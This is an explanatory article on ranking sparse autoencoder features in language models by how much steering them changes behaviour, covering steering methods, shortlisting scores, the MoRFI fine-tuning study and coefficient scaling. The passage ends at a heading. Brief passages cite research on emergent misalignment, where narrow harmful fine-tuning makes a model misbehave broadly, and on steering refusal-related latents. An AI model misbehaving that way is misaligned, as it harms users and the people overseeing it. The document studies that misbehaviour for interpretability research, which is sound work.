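# Ranking sparse autoencoder features by how much steering them changes a model's behaviour

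## Model features, steering and what a ranking by effect measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few components from a very large set. Researchers call these components features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a bug in code or a flattering tone. To find the features that matter to a given behaviour, an experimenter can steer the model by pushing its activity along each feature in turn, measure how much the behaviour changes, and rank the features by the size of the change.

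Such a ranking can help identify what fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, has changed inside a model. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) ranked features in three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3) after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts had impaired their recall. They suggested that steering the right features could correct wrong answers while a model runs. A ranking can also test an explanation of a feature, since steering a feature labelled "baseball" should produce text about baseball. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) treat steering as a causal experiment of this kind, partly because a label inferred from the texts that activate a feature can change with the dataset used.

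Ordinary prompting is a strong alternative to feature steering for controlling a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their replies. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.894 and steering with SAE features averaged 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen chose their features more carefully and did much better, though still not as well as prompting. For now, diagnosis and testing look like better reasons to rank features than control.

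### The residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, with 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Each of the model's layers in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones but does no processing itself.

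Each layer passes information to later layers by adding to a shared vector, so an experimenter can add a vector of their own halfway through the model. Later layers receive it in the same way as the output of earlier layers, and it stays there unless a later layer removes it.

Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is little reason to expect any single number in the stream to mean anything by itself. SAE research starts from two hypotheses. The first is that models represent concepts as directions in this space. The second, called superposition, is that models fit in more of these directions than the space has dimensions by making them nearly perpendicular.

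### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes one residual-stream vector *h* and passes it through an encoder and then a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The matrices *W* and the offsets *b* come from training. The list *z* is much longer than *h*, with 32,768 entries in the SAEs that Dimakopoulos and colleagues used for Llama and Gemma, and 65,536 in the one for Mistral. Each entry *z_i* is the activation of one latent, or candidate feature, and measures how strongly that latent fires. The vector *d_i*, a column of the decoder matrix, is the latent's decoder direction, which it contributes to the reconstruction when it fires.

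Training balances a penalty on the distance between *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ* against a penalty on activations, which keeps all but a few latents from firing on any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The rest is error, and it is large enough that replacing *h* with *ĥ* would disturb the model before any steering.

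Activations are usually non-negative because of the function *σ*. The common choice, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero. A variant, JumpReLU, also turns positive numbers into zero if they are below a threshold that the SAE learns for each latent. A latent therefore contributes a positive amount of its direction or nothing, and an opposite concept needs its own latent. One exception is the SAE that *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes for features that run in both directions.

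Doubling *d_i* and halving *z_i* leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the length of a decoder direction is arbitrary. Dimakopoulos and colleagues scale every direction to length one and multiply *z_i* by the original length. The same coefficient then gives a push of the same size for every latent, so the comparison between latents is fair in at least that respect.

### Steering, clamping and ablation

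Steering adds a multiple of a decoder direction to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + c\,\alpha\,d$$

Here *d* is the unit decoder direction, the positive coefficient *α* sets the size of the change, and *c* is +1 for positive steering and −1 for negative steering. The experimenter makes the change at one layer and then runs the rest of the model. *MoRFI* steers at the middle layer and measures *α* in units of the average length of a residual-stream vector there, so a coefficient of 0.5 adds a vector half that long.

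Steering with the wrong sign can hide an effect entirely. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, describes one such bug. The first version of its steering code treated each learned direction as pointing the same way as the true feature. In one test model the direction pointed the opposite way, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0 when it should have been positive. The corrected code requires the sign as an explicit input.

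Clamping, which Templeton and colleagues used, sets a latent's activation to a chosen value *a*. The experimenter encodes *h*, sets aside the reconstruction error *h* − *ĥ*, overwrites *z_i* with *a*, decodes, and adds the error back. Everything cancels except the one latent's own term:

$$h' = h + (a - z_i)\,d_i$$

So clamping is also an addition along the decoder direction, but the amount depends on how strongly the latent was already firing. Ablation is the case *a* = 0, which subtracts whatever the latent was contributing. Suppose a latent has activation 3 on one token and 0 on the next, and measure every push in the same units:

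| Intervention | Change along *d* where activation is 3 | Change along *d* where activation is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive steering by 5 | +5 | +5 |
| Negative steering by 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Clamping to 5 | +2 | +5 |
| Ablation | −3 | 0 |

Negative steering differs from switching a latent off (ablation) because it subtracts the same amount on every token, including those where the latent was inactive. Ablation is the more conservative test, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of image encoders, prefers it because it "has no strength to tune". However, ablation cannot show what a latent does on text where it never fires.

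Two related interventions have similar names. Mean-ablation replaces the activation with a reference average instead of zero. Directional ablation removes the entire component of *h* along *d*, regardless of which latents contributed to it.

The choice of intervention affects the results. When Wu and colleagues steered the same latents by both methods, the average score was 0.165 with addition and 0.088 with clamping. The scores were closer, at 0.140 and 0.120, at the later of the two layers they tried in Gemma 2 9B. A ranking made with one intervention may well not hold for the other.

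### The question a ranking answers

Of thousands of latents, which ones change the target behaviour most when someone intervenes on them? If the behaviour is answering questions correctly, and *A* stands for accuracy, the steering effect of latent *k* is

$$\Delta_k(c,\alpha) = A(\text{steered along } d_k) - A(\text{unsteered})$$

A latent's effect depends on the sign and coefficient used to steer it. Because the later layers are nonlinear, steering with opposite signs need not have opposite effects. Anyone ranking latents must therefore choose which of these effects to sort by.

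Looking for latents that fire when the behaviour occurs would take much less compute than intervening on them, but a latent can fire with the behaviour without affecting it. In a small invented model, for example, the residual stream has just two numbers, *x* and *y*. An early layer sets both to 2 when a prompt is in French and leaves both at 0 when it is in English. Latent P has the decoder direction (1, 0) and latent Q has (0, 1), so both fire at strength 2 on every French prompt and never on an English one. The later layers compute the score 3*y* − 3, and the model replies in French if the score is positive.

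P and Q both predict a French reply perfectly, but only Q affects whether the model gives one. Ablating P on a French prompt leaves the score at 3, and the model still replies in French. Ablating Q lowers the score to −3, and the model replies in English. On an English prompt, steering P by +2 changes nothing, while steering Q by +2 switches the reply to French.

More data from ordinary prompts would not help. Suppose the later layers computed 3*x* − 3 instead. Every activation and reply on ordinary prompts would be the same, but P would now control the language and Q would have no effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Ordinary prompts show a model's response only to the variation they contain. In the toy model, *x* and *y* always move together on these prompts, but steering moves one without the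 other. Activations and outputs alone therefore cannot determine even the sign of steering's effect. That requires intervening on the model or examining the later layers directly.

In the models that Guo and colleagues studied, nearly all of the typical steering vector lay outside the variation they observed across prompts. This is partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and eleven points can span at most ten of the thousands of dimensions.

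Guo and colleagues also give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked latents using their activations. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, even though it changed the residual stream four times as much as ablating the 23rd-ranked latent. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been suppressing the correct answer. Guo and colleagues picked the example after the fact as an illustration, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

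*AxBench* has broader evidence. For each of 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. These latents were much better at detecting concepts than the original ones, scoring 0.917 instead of 0.695 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

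A latent can also have an effect that nobody wants. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent in Gemma 2 that fires on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Steering with another latent, which promotes words for hair, produced fluent sentences about hair at the right strength. Both latents changed the output, so telling them apart requires a measure of the behaviour the experimenter cares about.

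### Accuracy, relative gain and the two sets of questions

*MoRFI* measures a latent's effect by accuracy, the share of factual questions the model answers correctly. Any reply that doesn't match the reference answer counts as wrong. Accuracy reflects only the net change, so a latent that corrects 900 answers and spoils 280 gets the same score as one that corrects 620 and spoils none. This matters because *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering varies between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

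Dimakopoulos and colleagues report most of their results as relative gains, the change in accuracy divided by the unsteered accuracy:

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{A_{steered} - A_{unsteered}}{A_{unsteered}}$$

The unknown-facts version of Llama, fine-tuned only on facts it did not already know, answered 17.8% of questions correctly. Negative steering of the best latent raised that to 23.8%, which is about 620 more correct answers out of 10,461. This is an increase of 6 percentage points, or a relative gain of 33.4%. The relative gain is easy to confuse with the 33.3% accuracy of the known-facts version, fine-tuned only on facts Llama already knew, but the steered model's accuracy is still well below that.

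The same percentage-point gain is also a larger relative gain when a model starts from a lower base. The best latent in Mistral has a gain of 6.2 percentage points and the best in Llama has 6.0, but the relative gains are 39.8% and 33.4% because Mistral started lower, at 15.7%.

Finally, an experimenter needs two separate sets of questions. They use the development set to rank the latents and choose a coefficient for each, and keep the test set for a final check. The check is needed because the best of many candidates scores well partly because it happens to suit the questions used to choose it. *MoRFI* has 10,461 development questions and 10,481 test questions. Wu and colleagues used only ten instructions per concept, five to choose the coefficient and the other five to score it.

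## How candidate features are shortlisted

Researchers use activations to shortlist latents and steer only those, because steering every latent would take far more computing. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 latents, and Dimakopoulos and colleagues allow two signs and 15 coefficients for each. A full sweep would take 983,040 passes through the 10,461 development questions, or about 10 billion answers. Recording activations takes much less computing because one pass captures every latent. For Llama, shortlisting cut the steering to about 3,200 passes at most.

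Researchers steer only the latents on the shortlist, so a ranking omits any useful latent that was left off, and its "best" latent is only the best of those tested. Including a useless latent does less harm, since it only wastes some compute before failing the steering test.

### Scores computed from activations

Most activation scores compare how a latent fires in two sets of cases, A and B. These might be prompts with and without an instruction, or the same prompts given to a model before and after fine-tuning. The simplest score is the difference in means:

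$$D_k = \bar{z}_k^{\,A} - \bar{z}_k^{\,B}$$

Here the bar stands for latent *k*'s average activation over a set. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) starts with this ranking in its search for latents that control emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data makes a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers ranked GPT-4o's latents by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, then narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

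Fine-tuning leaves most latents unchanged, which makes this kind of shortlisting easier. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), only 7–27% of latents shifted, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift. The researchers then read the explanations of the latents at the two extremes and picked about 30 per model to steer. This second filter relies on the explanations, and Jørgensen and Hansen found that such labels can change with the dataset used to produce them.

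A large difference in means can come from a few very strong activations. Counting how often a latent fires avoids this. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, looked for latents that respond to instructions such as "Translate the sentence to French". They built 800 pairs of prompts, with and without the instruction, and used six wordings of it so that the score would not reward latents tied to one phrasing. The score is the share of pairs in which the instruction switches the latent on:

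$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[z_{k,i}^{\text{with}} > 0 \ \text{and}\ z_{k,i}^{\text{without}} = 0\right]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent that goes from 0 to 0.01 counts as much as one that goes from 0 to 10, and a latent that was already firing and triples in strength is not counted. He et al. kept the top 15 latents. In one of their examples, the 13th latent was associated with French words, but the 14th with "here" and "below".

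Mutual information measures how much a latent's activation reveals about the model's behaviour, whatever the shape of the relationship. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used it for cases where a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. The behaviour *Y* is then either following the document or relying on memory:

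$$I(Z_k;Y) = \sum_{z}\sum_{y} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

Suppose the model follows the document half the time and relies on memory the other half. A hypothetical latent fires at strength 1 whenever the model follows the document, and at 0 or 2, equally often, when it relies on memory. Its average activation is 1 in both cases, so the difference in means is zero. But the activation reveals the behaviour exactly, so the mutual information is one bit, the maximum for a two-way choice. Because mutual information has no sign, Zhao and colleagues use the difference in means to decide which behaviour a latent favours, which would not work for this latent. In their experiments, the mutual information score needed about 128 examples to work well.

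*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares these three scores and a fourth method, which keeps only latents that stand out in both average strength and frequency. All four rely on the assumption that a latent with a higher score will have a larger effect when steered.

### Correlation with correct answers

When the behaviour of interest is accuracy, a researcher can score latents directly against right and wrong answers. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, do this with the Pearson correlation:

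$$r_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_k, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_k)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

Here *y* records whether each answer was correct. The method takes activations from the tokens the model generates, because those are closer to the output than the question's tokens. For longer replies, it uses the latent's highest activation in the reply. One version picks the most positively correlated latent in each layer and steers with all of them together, using each latent's average activation on correct answers as its coefficient.

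On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B from 52.21% to 55.48%. Using mutual information instead of correlation gave 54.97%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On ambiguous questions from a test of social bias, mutual information did better, with 64.81% against 62.06%. I would treat the two as roughly equal on this evidence, although Cho and colleagues conclude that correlation is the better score.

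With the correct/incorrect labels shuffled, the same procedure scored 6.24%, and with randomly chosen latents it scored 6.29%. Both are well below the 25% or so expected from guessing among MMLU's four options, so steering with badly chosen latents had evidently stopped the model from giving usable answers. This makes the controls easy to beat. A harder comparison is an unsteered model forced to answer A, B, C or D, which scored 55.39%, against 56.32% for steering in the same run. Better formatting could therefore explain much of the gain. Cho and colleagues reply that steering still reached 55.12% after they removed every latent related to formatting.

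Another version of the method tests the shortlisted latents by steering and drops any that don't improve performance over the unsteered model. The number kept depends heavily on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, this test kept 27 of 31 latents for refusing harmful requests, but only 5 of 31 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

Cho and colleagues shortlist only positively correlated latents. When they subtracted the most negatively correlated latent, MMLU accuracy barely changed. Subtracting one from every layer cut Gemma's MMLU-Pro score from 14.00% to 0.66%. They report that the method needs at least 100 examples and gives stable results at about 4,000.

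### Fine-tuning on known and unknown facts

All of these scores compare two conditions, which can differ in many ways at once. Dimakopoulos and colleagues instead took one property of the fine-tuning data, the share of facts that the model did not already know, varied it in steps, and looked for latents that changed with it.

*MoRFI* bases its experiment on *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, in which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2. Both papers take their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata database into questions such as "Where was [person] born?" The version in *MoRFI* covers 12 kinds of fact and has 81,700 training questions, plus development and test sets.

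To find out what a model knows before fine-tuning, the researchers ask it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt they record the model's greedy answer, made by always choosing the likeliest next token, and 16 more answers with some randomness. Gekhman and colleagues sort the facts into four categories by the results:

| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Random answers (160) | Example for PaLM 2 |
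|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? |

The first three categories count as known. A fact can count as known for one model and unknown for another, so each model needs its own training sets. For Gemma 2 9B, 31,056 of the training questions (38%) were unknown.

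Dimakopoulos and colleagues then built seven training sets of equal size for each model, with 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% unknown facts. They trained on each set for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 epochs (passes through the data), and also stopped one run early, at the point where development accuracy peaked. That gives 42 fine-tuned versions of each model. After 50 epochs, the versions at the two ends of the range scored as follows on the development questions:

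| Model | Only known facts | Only unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 31.9% | 15.7% |

The development questions do not appear in the training data, so a model has to answer them from what it learned before fine-tuning. The results for PaLM 2 show the loss of that knowledge more directly. After fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, it answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs.

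Because the training sets are all the same size, those with more unknown facts have fewer known ones, and the shortage of known facts might have caused the damage. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by deleting the unknown facts from each mixture and training on the rest. After 50 epochs, the models trained on these smaller sets did better than those trained on the full mixtures, so the unknown facts were themselves harmful.

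Fine-tuning changes the known-facts model too, so it is an imperfect baseline. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), training only on known facts kept accuracy on HighlyKnown facts at about 95%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to about 80%. But training only on HighlyKnown facts seemed to suppress recall of WeaklyKnown ones.

### From 42 models to a list of latents

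The first algorithm in *MoRFI* (Monotonic Relationship Feature Identification) searches for latents whose average activation rises or falls steadily as the share of unknown facts grows. Dimakopoulos and colleagues run the development questions through all 42 versions of a model and record the latent activations at the middle layer, averaged over each prompt's tokens. For Llama, this produces about 14 billion numbers.

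The algorithm first draws a bootstrap resample of 10,461 questions, chosen at random with replacement from the development set. It averages each latent's activation over these questions and then over the six training lengths, which gives seven averages per latent, one for each mixture. It does this for 1,000 resamples.

Two tests then check each set of seven numbers for a trend. Spearman's test ranks the numbers from lowest to highest and compares each number's rank with its place in the sequence. If *g* is the gap between the two, the correlation for seven numbers without ties is

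$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum g^2}{7(7^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum g^2}{56}$$

The Mann-Kendall test looks at all 21 pairs of mixtures and counts how many are in rising order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{rising pairs} - \text{falling pairs}}{21}$$

Both measures run from −1 for a steady fall to +1 for a steady rise. A latent has to pass both tests at the 0.05 level, with no correction for the thousands of latents tested. With seven untied numbers, a rising latent passes the Mann-Kendall test only if at most three of the 21 pairs are out of order. Any latent that passes it also passes Spearman's test, so Spearman's test excludes no further latents here.

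For each latent that passed, the algorithm then subtracts the average activation at 0% unknown from the average at 100%. It keeps the 1,000 latents with the largest rises and the 1,000 with the largest falls. A latent reaches the final shortlist only if it appears in the same list in all 1,000 resamples.

Two invented latents show how the trend tests work. These are their average activations in one resample:

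| Share of unknown facts | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent R | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Latent S | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Latent R has one pair of values out of order, where it dips from 0.24 to 0.23. Each of those values is one rank out of place, so ρ = 1 − 2/56 = 0.96, and τ = (20 − 1)/21 = 0.90. Latent R passes both tests, with a total rise of 0.24.

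Latent S rises by 0.50, about twice as much as R, so ranking by the difference in means between the two end models would put it well ahead of R. But it jumps when unknown facts are first added, declines through the next four mixtures and jumps again at the end. Only 10 of its 21 pairs are in rising order, so τ = (10 − 11)/21 = −0.05, and ρ is only 0.11. It fails both tests, so its large endpoint difference is never used.

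Excluding S makes sense if its jumps are accidents of particular training runs, but the same rule could also exclude a latent that matters. If a little unfamiliar material were enough to switch a latent fully on, its activation would jump between 0% and 10% and then fluctuate around a constant level, so the rule could easily exclude it too.

The resampling shows whether a trend depends on which questions the researchers used, but not whether it would reappear if they repeated the fine-tuning, because they trained each combination of mixture and length only once. Averaging over six training lengths gives some protection against one odd run, but all six use the same underlying model and the same kinds of fact.

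### The latents that remain

The latents that survive form two groups. Increasing latents fire more strongly as the share of unknown facts grows, and decreasing latents fire less strongly. The percentages give each group's share of all the latents in the SAE:

| Model | Increasing | Decreasing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 160 (0.5%) | 261 (0.8%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 713 (2.2%) | 463 (1.4%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 642 (1.0%) | 611 (0.9%) |

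These lists overlap only partly with lists of the same length made from differences in means. Dimakopoulos and colleagues also ran the algorithm with the two variables swapped, averaging over the mixtures and looking for trends across training lengths. This produced several of the same latents, but the researchers concentrate on the first set of lists because longer training can change a model in ways unrelated to unknown facts.

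Dimakopoulos and colleagues steer every latent on both lists in both directions, because a latent's trend does not determine which direction will help. An increasing latent might be interfering with recall, in which case subtracting it should help, or partly compensating for the damage, in which case adding more of it could help.

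## Measuring each feature's effect and ranking the results

An experimenter steers the model along each shortlisted latent and records the change in accuracy. That change depends on how far steering moves the residual stream. Papers use different units for this distance, so a coefficient of 1 can mean a much larger move in one paper than in another.

### Units for the coefficient

Dimakopoulos and colleagues calculate their unit, the average length of a residual-stream vector, over the tokens of Alpaca, a public set of instructions with replies. With the unit *s* written out, the intervention is

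$$h' = h + c\,\alpha\,s\,d, \qquad s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_i\rVert$$

Their figures imply that *s* is about 11 in Llama, 227 in Gemma and 8 in Mistral, so a coefficient of 0.5 adds a vector of length 5.6, 114 and 4.0 respectively. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also measured steering strength relative to the typical length of a vector at the steered layer.

It makes sense to measure steering strength relative to the length of the residual stream vector, because each later layer rescales that vector to a standard size before using it. Adding a steering vector of length 5 at right angles to a residual stream vector of length 8 turns it by 32 degrees, but the same addition turns a vector of length 227 by only about 1 degree.

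*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) uses raw coefficients on directions of length one and sets the range for each model from its average vector length. The range is ±1000 in Qwen3 1.7B, where the average is 1577, ±400 in Gemma 2 2B (772) and ±10 in Llama 3.1 8B (35). But the Qwen average comes from prompts, and vectors for generated tokens were only about 840 long. A coefficient of 1000 was therefore about 0.6 times the length of a typical vector while the model processed the prompt, and 1.2 times while it generated the reply. The same problem could affect *MoRFI*, since tokens in Alpaca may have vectors of a different length from those in brief factual questions.

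Raw coefficients also make layers hard to compare. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) steered latents linked to refusal, using the same coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer tested. In Gemma 2 9B, 3% of the latents at layer 20 failed to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points, compared with 46% at layer 36. The deeper latents may have less influence, or the same coefficients may change the vectors at that depth by a different proportion.

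Arad and colleagues measure the push against the SAE's activations instead. They run a prompt through the model, find the highest activation of any latent on it, and add a multiple *f* of that number to the latent they want to steer:

$$z_i' = z_i + f\,z_{max}$$

They then decode the altered activations without adding back the reconstruction error, so part of the change in the output may come from that error. They use factors from 0.2 to 20 in the main experiments and up to 100 on *AxBench*.

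Guo and colleagues tried yet another unit, the highest activation that each latent reached on their own evaluation prompts. The table compares the four, assuming decoder directions of length one:

| Unit | Used by | Same push for every latent? | Same push for every prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a residual-stream vector | Dimakopoulos and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Raw length | Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | Yes | Yes |
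| Highest activation of any latent on the prompt | Arad and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Highest activation of the latent itself | Guo and colleagues | No | Yes |

The unit used to set steering strength can reverse a ranking. Suppose steering along latent J raises accuracy by 2 percentage points per unit of length, and steering along latent K raises it by 1. J's highest activation is 2 and K's is 8. With a push of length 4, accuracy rises by 8 points for J and 4 for K, so J ranks first. With a push equal to each latent's highest activation, accuracy rises by 4 points for J and 8 for K, so K ranks first. Both rankings are correct. Equal pushes measure how sensitive the model is to each direction, while pushes scaled to each latent measure how much influence it has over the range where it normally fires.

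Tuning the coefficient separately for each latent removes most of this problem, because changing the unit then changes only the number assigned to each steering strength, not the effect of steering at that strength. The unit still matters if the range of coefficients tested is too small to reach a latent's best one, or if the steering strength varies between prompts.

### How accuracy changes with strength

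As the coefficient grows, accuracy typically changes little at first, rises to a peak and then falls as the text breaks down. In *MoRFI*, the curves for the twelve leading latents, four in each model, are smooth with a single peak. These curves come from versions of each model whose training stopped early, so they are only indirect evidence about the versions used for the ranking, which were trained for 50 epochs. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a "roughly single-peaked pattern" for prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. The number of answers that steering revised rose and then fell as steering strength increased.

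Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the peak with a simplified model that has no further layers after the steered one. It converts the internal vector directly into a score for each possible next token. Each unit of steering strength therefore adds a fixed amount, *M(z)*, to the score of token *z*. If *p*₀ is the unsteered probability, the steered probability is

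$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \sum_{z'} p_\alpha(z')\,M(z')$$

The sum on the right is the average of *M* over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its *M* is above this average. Stronger steering shifts probability towards the tokens with the largest *M*, which raises the average. Most tokens that gain at first therefore end up below the average and start to lose probability, and only those with the very largest *M* gain throughout.

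An invented example shows how this produces a peak in accuracy. A model is choosing between a wrong answer with *M* = 0, the correct answer with *M* = 1, and a stock word with *M* = 3 that fits the latent's general topic but answers nothing:

| Strength | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Stock word | Likeliest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 40% | 5% | Wrong answer |
| 0.25 | 47% | 44% | 9% | Wrong answer |
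| 0.5 | 38% | 46% | 16% | Correct answer |
| 1 | 21% | 41% | 38% | Correct answer |
| 1.5 | 8% | 26% | 66% | Stock word |

At a steering strength of 0.25, the probabilities have changed but the reply hasn't, so accuracy stays the same. By 1.5, the stock word has replaced the original reply. Other questions would switch at other strengths, so accuracy averaged over thousands of questions changes smoothly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the strength at which a token's probability peaks varies with the context, so using a single coefficient for every question is always a compromise.

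Real transformers have more layers after the steered one, and they normalise the vector before the final step. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, as a result, the output at very large strengths depends only on the steering direction and no longer on the prompt. They tested the theory on eleven language models. The probabilities of most tokens related to the steered concept rose and fell as expected, but a few of these tokens became the most likely next tokens at high strength. For example, when they steered towards mathematics at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

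Their steering vectors are differences in means between texts with and without a concept, and they leave SAE directions to future work. The formula for *p_α* holds for any added direction in the simplified model, so the same reasoning should apply at least roughly to SAE directions. Experiments are needed to test how well the formula describes steering a latent halfway through a model, where many nonlinear layers follow.

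One of their theorems concerns cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. If a model has learned its training data perfectly, steering it in either direction at strengths near zero raises this penalty on that data by an amount proportional to *α*², so the model gets slightly worse overall. This doesn't rule out the gains in *MoRFI*, because Dimakopoulos and colleagues start from a model that has room to improve after being damaged by fine-tuning, and they test it on questions outside the fine-tuning data.

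### When the behaviour keeps rising

Whether a curve peaks depends partly on what the experimenter measures. In the theory, the total probability of the steered concept rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off without falling. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports steering a model towards seven styles of question. As the coefficient grew, the output matched the target style more closely, but fluency and formatting got worse. Ranking latents by style match alone would therefore reward steering that damages the text.

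Accuracy on short factual questions is safer in this respect, because a garbled reply counts as wrong. For open-ended behaviour, experimenters need a separate limit on damage, and several methods set one:

- In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers use the highest strength that keeps incoherent replies at or below 10%.
- Arad and colleagues choose the factor that gives the best ratio of success to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text looks to a language model.
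- *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares methods at equal coherence. A binary search starts with coefficients between 0 and 10 and keeps halving the range to find where coherence crosses a target. This works only if coherence falls steadily with strength.
- Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that stays within a set loss of quality.

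Each of these depends on a good measure of text quality. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a standard detector, which checks for very short replies and repeated words or characters, misses many degraded replies. They steered Qwen with a latent that fires when the model says it has no feelings. At a coefficient of +500, the detector flagged none of the 96 replies, but only 12 of them avoided recycling phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

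The same experiments show that a fall in the measured behaviour can mean that the model has broken down, or that it has switched to another coherent behaviour that the experimenter isn't measuring. In Qwen, the share of replies with a disclaimer dropped from 87.5% to 34.4% at +500, as the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. A similar latent in Gemma 2 2B gives a clearer example of a switch. Subtracting it with a coefficient of 200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, and every reply used a collective "we", while the vocabulary stayed as varied as before. With another Qwen latent, the rate of philosophical vocabulary fell to 1.4% at +1000, but 88.9% of those replies were loops or word salad.

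Not every curve has a single peak. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes steering five traits of a model that uses software tools. Autonomy and deference rose to a peak and then collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths and changed to a new stable behaviour at high ones. Steering for persistence and for judging risk only suppressed the model's usual behaviour. A search that stopped at the first decline would have missed the change in tool use.

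That paper also concludes that how much steering a model can tolerate depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. Its main comparison is weak, since the vector that caused a collapse at a multiplier of 3 was also 2.7 times as long as the one that didn't. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen have better evidence, because they compared pushes that changed the length and angle of Qwen's vectors by about the same amount. Subtracting three related latents together replaced the content of 7 of 72 replies with meaningless codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. This difference is a good reason to tune the coefficient for each latent.

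### *MoRFI*'s second algorithm

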